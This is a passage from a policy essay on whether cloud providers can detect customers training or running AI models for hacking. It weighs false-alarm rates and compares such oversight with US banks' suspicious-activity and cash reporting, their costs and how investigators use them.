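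Training is also getting harder to distinguish from inference. Developers now improve finished models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that worked. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on the method, such training spends most of its time generating attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) reports that developers often generate them with the same software that serves ordinary users. The two workloads still differ, because a trainer has a whole batch of tasks ready at once instead of waiting for users' requests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

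Someone teaching a model to hack would probably use reinforcement learning, because a computer can check automatically whether a practice break-in succeeded. Much of that training could look like inference to a cloud provider.

### Why the purpose stays hidden

Even with a perfect test for training, a provider could not tell what the model is for. Defenders and criminals can run the same model on the same chips for the same number of hours, and the readings will match. The number of chips rented doesn't identify criminals either, because a break-in like those in the British test needs no more chips than many ordinary customers rent.

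Egan and Heim propose that providers collect a short statement of purpose from their largest customers, but they admit that such statements are hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope that similar technology will one day let customers prove facts about their code without revealing it. Honest developers could use such proof to clear themselves of suspicion, but hackers would provide it only if providers refused to rent to them otherwise.

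The best evidence of a customer's purpose is the traffic leaving the rented machine, which can expose a customer who launches attacks from it. This traffic reveals much less about a customer who only runs an AI model on the machine, because the attack may never pass through that provider's network.

### The customer behind the customer

A hacker may also hide behind a reseller or front company, use somebody else's account, divide the work among several providers, or own the machines.

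An identity check does not catch a hacker using a stolen account, because the account belongs to a real company that passed the check. The provider's main clue is a sudden change in use. Splitting a training run between providers is harder to hide. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the speed of each customer's cluster as well as the running total of operations, because someone who does half a run with one provider and half with another still needs a very fast cluster at both. Cloud providers cannot detect activity on machines the hacker owns.

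The trade in AI chips suggests that sellers can easily lose track of the final user. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between NVIDIA and the company Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. A cloud company probably can't know who is behind every reseller's small customers if it can be unclear where the chips from such large deals went.

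The Commerce Department responded to such cases with the interim rule of November 16, 2026. Chip exporters and data centers must now investigate whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The Megaspeed case can't show how often sellers fail to identify the final user, and smugglers who aren't caught don't appear in any statistics.

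Tracing owners inside the United States is also difficult. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected help from a new federal register of who controls each company, run by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted about 99% of the entities that would have had to file, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Officials checking a cloud customer's stated owners would therefore find very few American companies in the register.

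### Nine hackers among a thousand alarms

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers, 10 of whom are hackers. It runs an automatic check that catches 90% of hackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented. The check is also better than any of the methods described above, which only look for training.

Hackers flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9

Innocent customers flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

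The company now has about 1,009 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them are right. If each takes an investigator one day, checking them all will take four people a year. Most of the alarms are false more because hackers are rare than because the check is poor. For half of the alarms to be right, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent customer in 11,000.

| Invented case | Customers | Hackers | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
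|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all customers | 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| A second, unrelated check on those flagged | 1,009 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| One check on the very largest customers | 50 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 65% |

The second row shows why a provider should combine several signs, such as an odd payment, a sudden jump in use and strange outgoing traffic. The improvement is this large only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A security firm that attacks its clients' networks with their permission, for example, will look like a hacker on both checks.

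How accurate an alarm needs to be depends on what the provider does in response. Even if 99% of alarms are wrong, it is tolerable to send the customer a question or slow their outgoing traffic for an hour, but closing the account or reporting the customer to the police is much harder to justify.

### What happens to the banks' reports

American banks have long faced this problem, under two reporting duties that resemble those proposed for computing. They must report every cash transaction above $10,000 in a day, whoever makes it, much as a cluster owner would report every cluster above a certain speed. They must also file suspicious activity reports on conduct that looks illicit, which is roughly what Microsoft now wants cloud companies to do.

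FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in a year. Casinos, money transmitters and other firms file many of them. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.19 million suspicious activity reports in calendar year 2025, according to *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. It puts the total for all filers at 4.1 million, which is lower than FinCEN's figure, so the count varies with the source and the twelve months covered.

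The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks, gives the fullest public account of the work behind these reports. In 2017 the banks' systems produced about 16 million alerts. After reviewing them, the banks filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, the authorities followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. Combining these rates gives roughly one follow-up for every 625 alerts. Sanctions checks had an even lower yield, with a median of one true match in 2.5 million.

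The institute lobbies for banks, which would like to file fewer reports. Its 4% figure probably understates how much the authorities use the reports, because a detective can read one without contacting the bank. FinCEN says that 464 agencies can search its database and that officials ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025.

According to FinCEN, somebody had already filed at least one report about the main suspect in 88.6% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a report. At the FBI, 47.6% of active investigations in the organised-crime drug programme and 15.1% of those into international terrorism were linked to reports. So reports help investigators who already have a suspect far more often than they identify a new one.

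It is unclear how much suspicious activity reports help. FinCEN cites a survey in which 91% of users called the information valuable, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that satisfied users don't prove that a system works. GAO (2024) found that only 2 to 10% of users had answered FinCEN's surveys between 2018 and 2022. Cato estimates that the IRS opened about 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025, which would mean that around 275 started from a suspicious activity report, or one investigation for every 17,000 reports filed. Other agencies also start cases from these reports, so the true rate is higher, but nobody seems to know by how much.

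One reason is that FinCEN "receives limited data from law enforcement agencies" on how they use the reports, according to an earlier GAO finding quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). FinCEN therefore can't fully tell banks which reports were useful, and a bank that fears a fine will presumably file whenever it is in doubt.

Reports of large cash transactions appear to be used even less. Investigators using FinCEN's portal opened only about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and removed at least 90% of the reports. A compute threshold could also generate too many reports if nobody updated it.

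In an earlier review, GAO cited an estimate that doubling the dollar thresholds for both types of report would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018, but suspicious activity reports by only 21%.

### What the reports cost the banks

The 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on these duties and spent about $2.4 billion. GAO examined 11 banks and found that identity checks made up 29% of the cost on average, and reporting 28%. A cloud scheme that verified customers but never reported any could therefore still be expensive.

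The Bank Policy Institute estimates that a suspicious activity report takes 21.4 hours of work, while FinCEN estimates about two, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. As a rough check from the other figures, if 28% of the 14,000 staff worked on reporting for 2,000 hours a year each, they had about 12 hours for every suspicious activity report. This suggests that FinCEN's estimate is much too low, although the calculation ignores the time staff spent on cash reports.

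If each report takes 12 hours, at the $118 an hour that the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed for customer checks, the invented cloud company would spend about $1,400 per report. A small server might bring in $60 a year. Reporting all 1,009 alarms would cost $1.4 million and name nine hackers, or about $160,000 per hacker. That would be cheap if one of the nine was about to attack a hospital, but whoever received the reports would still have to find that hacker among about a thousand others.

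### Where banks are a good model

The comparison with banks holds for the largest customers, and cloud companies may even have the easier job. Perhaps a few dozen organisations in the world rent enough chips to train a leading model. Their contracts are worth many millions of dollars and take time to negotiate, so a provider has the money and time for what banks call enhanced due diligence, which may include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. It can investigate every such customer without relying on alerts to choose which ones to check.

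The comparison with banks fails for people who rent ordinary servers. They are as numerous as bank customers, but cloud companies have weaker evidence about them. A bank sees the payment, which may itself be the crime, whereas a cloud company sees electricity use, hours and traffic, none of which is suspicious unless the traffic is plainly hostile.

Two lesser-known parts of the banking system would work better against hackers than mass reporting. One lets an agency with credible evidence against someone have FinCEN send the name to thousands of financial institutions, which search their records. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. A cloud version could start from a payment card or internet address that investigators had found after an attack. Because the suspicion would come from the attack,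 the thousand false alarms would not arise. Providers would need to have kept identity records, and Congress would probably have to amend the Stored Communications Act to allow the searches.

FinCEN's other useful programme helps victims of online fraud recover their money. Victims used it to report the theft of $362.6 million in fiscal 2025, and banks and foreign authorities froze half of that before the thieves could move it. The programme works because reports are passed on quickly and the victim already knows that a crime has happened, so nobody has to guess from a customer's habits whether he might be a criminal.

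Cloud companies would need to share information with one another, as banks do, to notice a customer who splits a training run among them. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and over 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing.

### Who would read the reports

Egan and Heim, who want a Commerce Department unit to run their scheme, note that the 2024 federal budget allotted FinCEN $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. If those staff divided 4.8 million suspicious activity reports evenly, each would have about 55 to read per working day, not counting cash reports. FinCEN can't read all the reports it receives, so it mainly runs a database for others to search.

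An office that received only cluster and training reports could read all of them. At most 15 companies would file each quarter, so it would get up to 60 reports a year, plus the answers to its questions. A few dozen people could handle that, but they would need to know how to judge a red-team test or a plan for protecting model weights, and AI companies pay such people very well. If the office also took suspicious activity reports from every web host, the cluster and training reports, which matter most, could easily get lost.

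The office would need real penalties as well. American regulators barely enforced banks' duty to report between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025. The $10,000 maximum fine backing the cluster proposal would hardly have had the same effect.

It would also need powers to act on an alarming report, which the 2024 proposal did not include. Microsoft wants legislation to set out graduated steps in advance, from demands for information and testing to limits on access to computing power. Microsoft also wants the government to coordinate how it receives incident reports, and to keep compulsory reports of serious incidents separate from protected sharing of near misses.

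Finally, the office would have to control who sees the files. FinCEN receives about 88,000 records a day, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026). By 2019, FinCEN had given complete copies of its data to 11 agencies, where about 35,000 people could use them. It had not documented why each agency needed a copy, and it never checked whether they still did. FinCEN accepted the auditors' recommendations and says it now requires a reassessment every five years.

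Carelessness with bank records mainly threatens privacy, but carelessness with developers' security plans could help a spy. The office that receives the reports should therefore log everyone who opens a file. The log would also show which reports nobody had used, so that companies could stop writing them.
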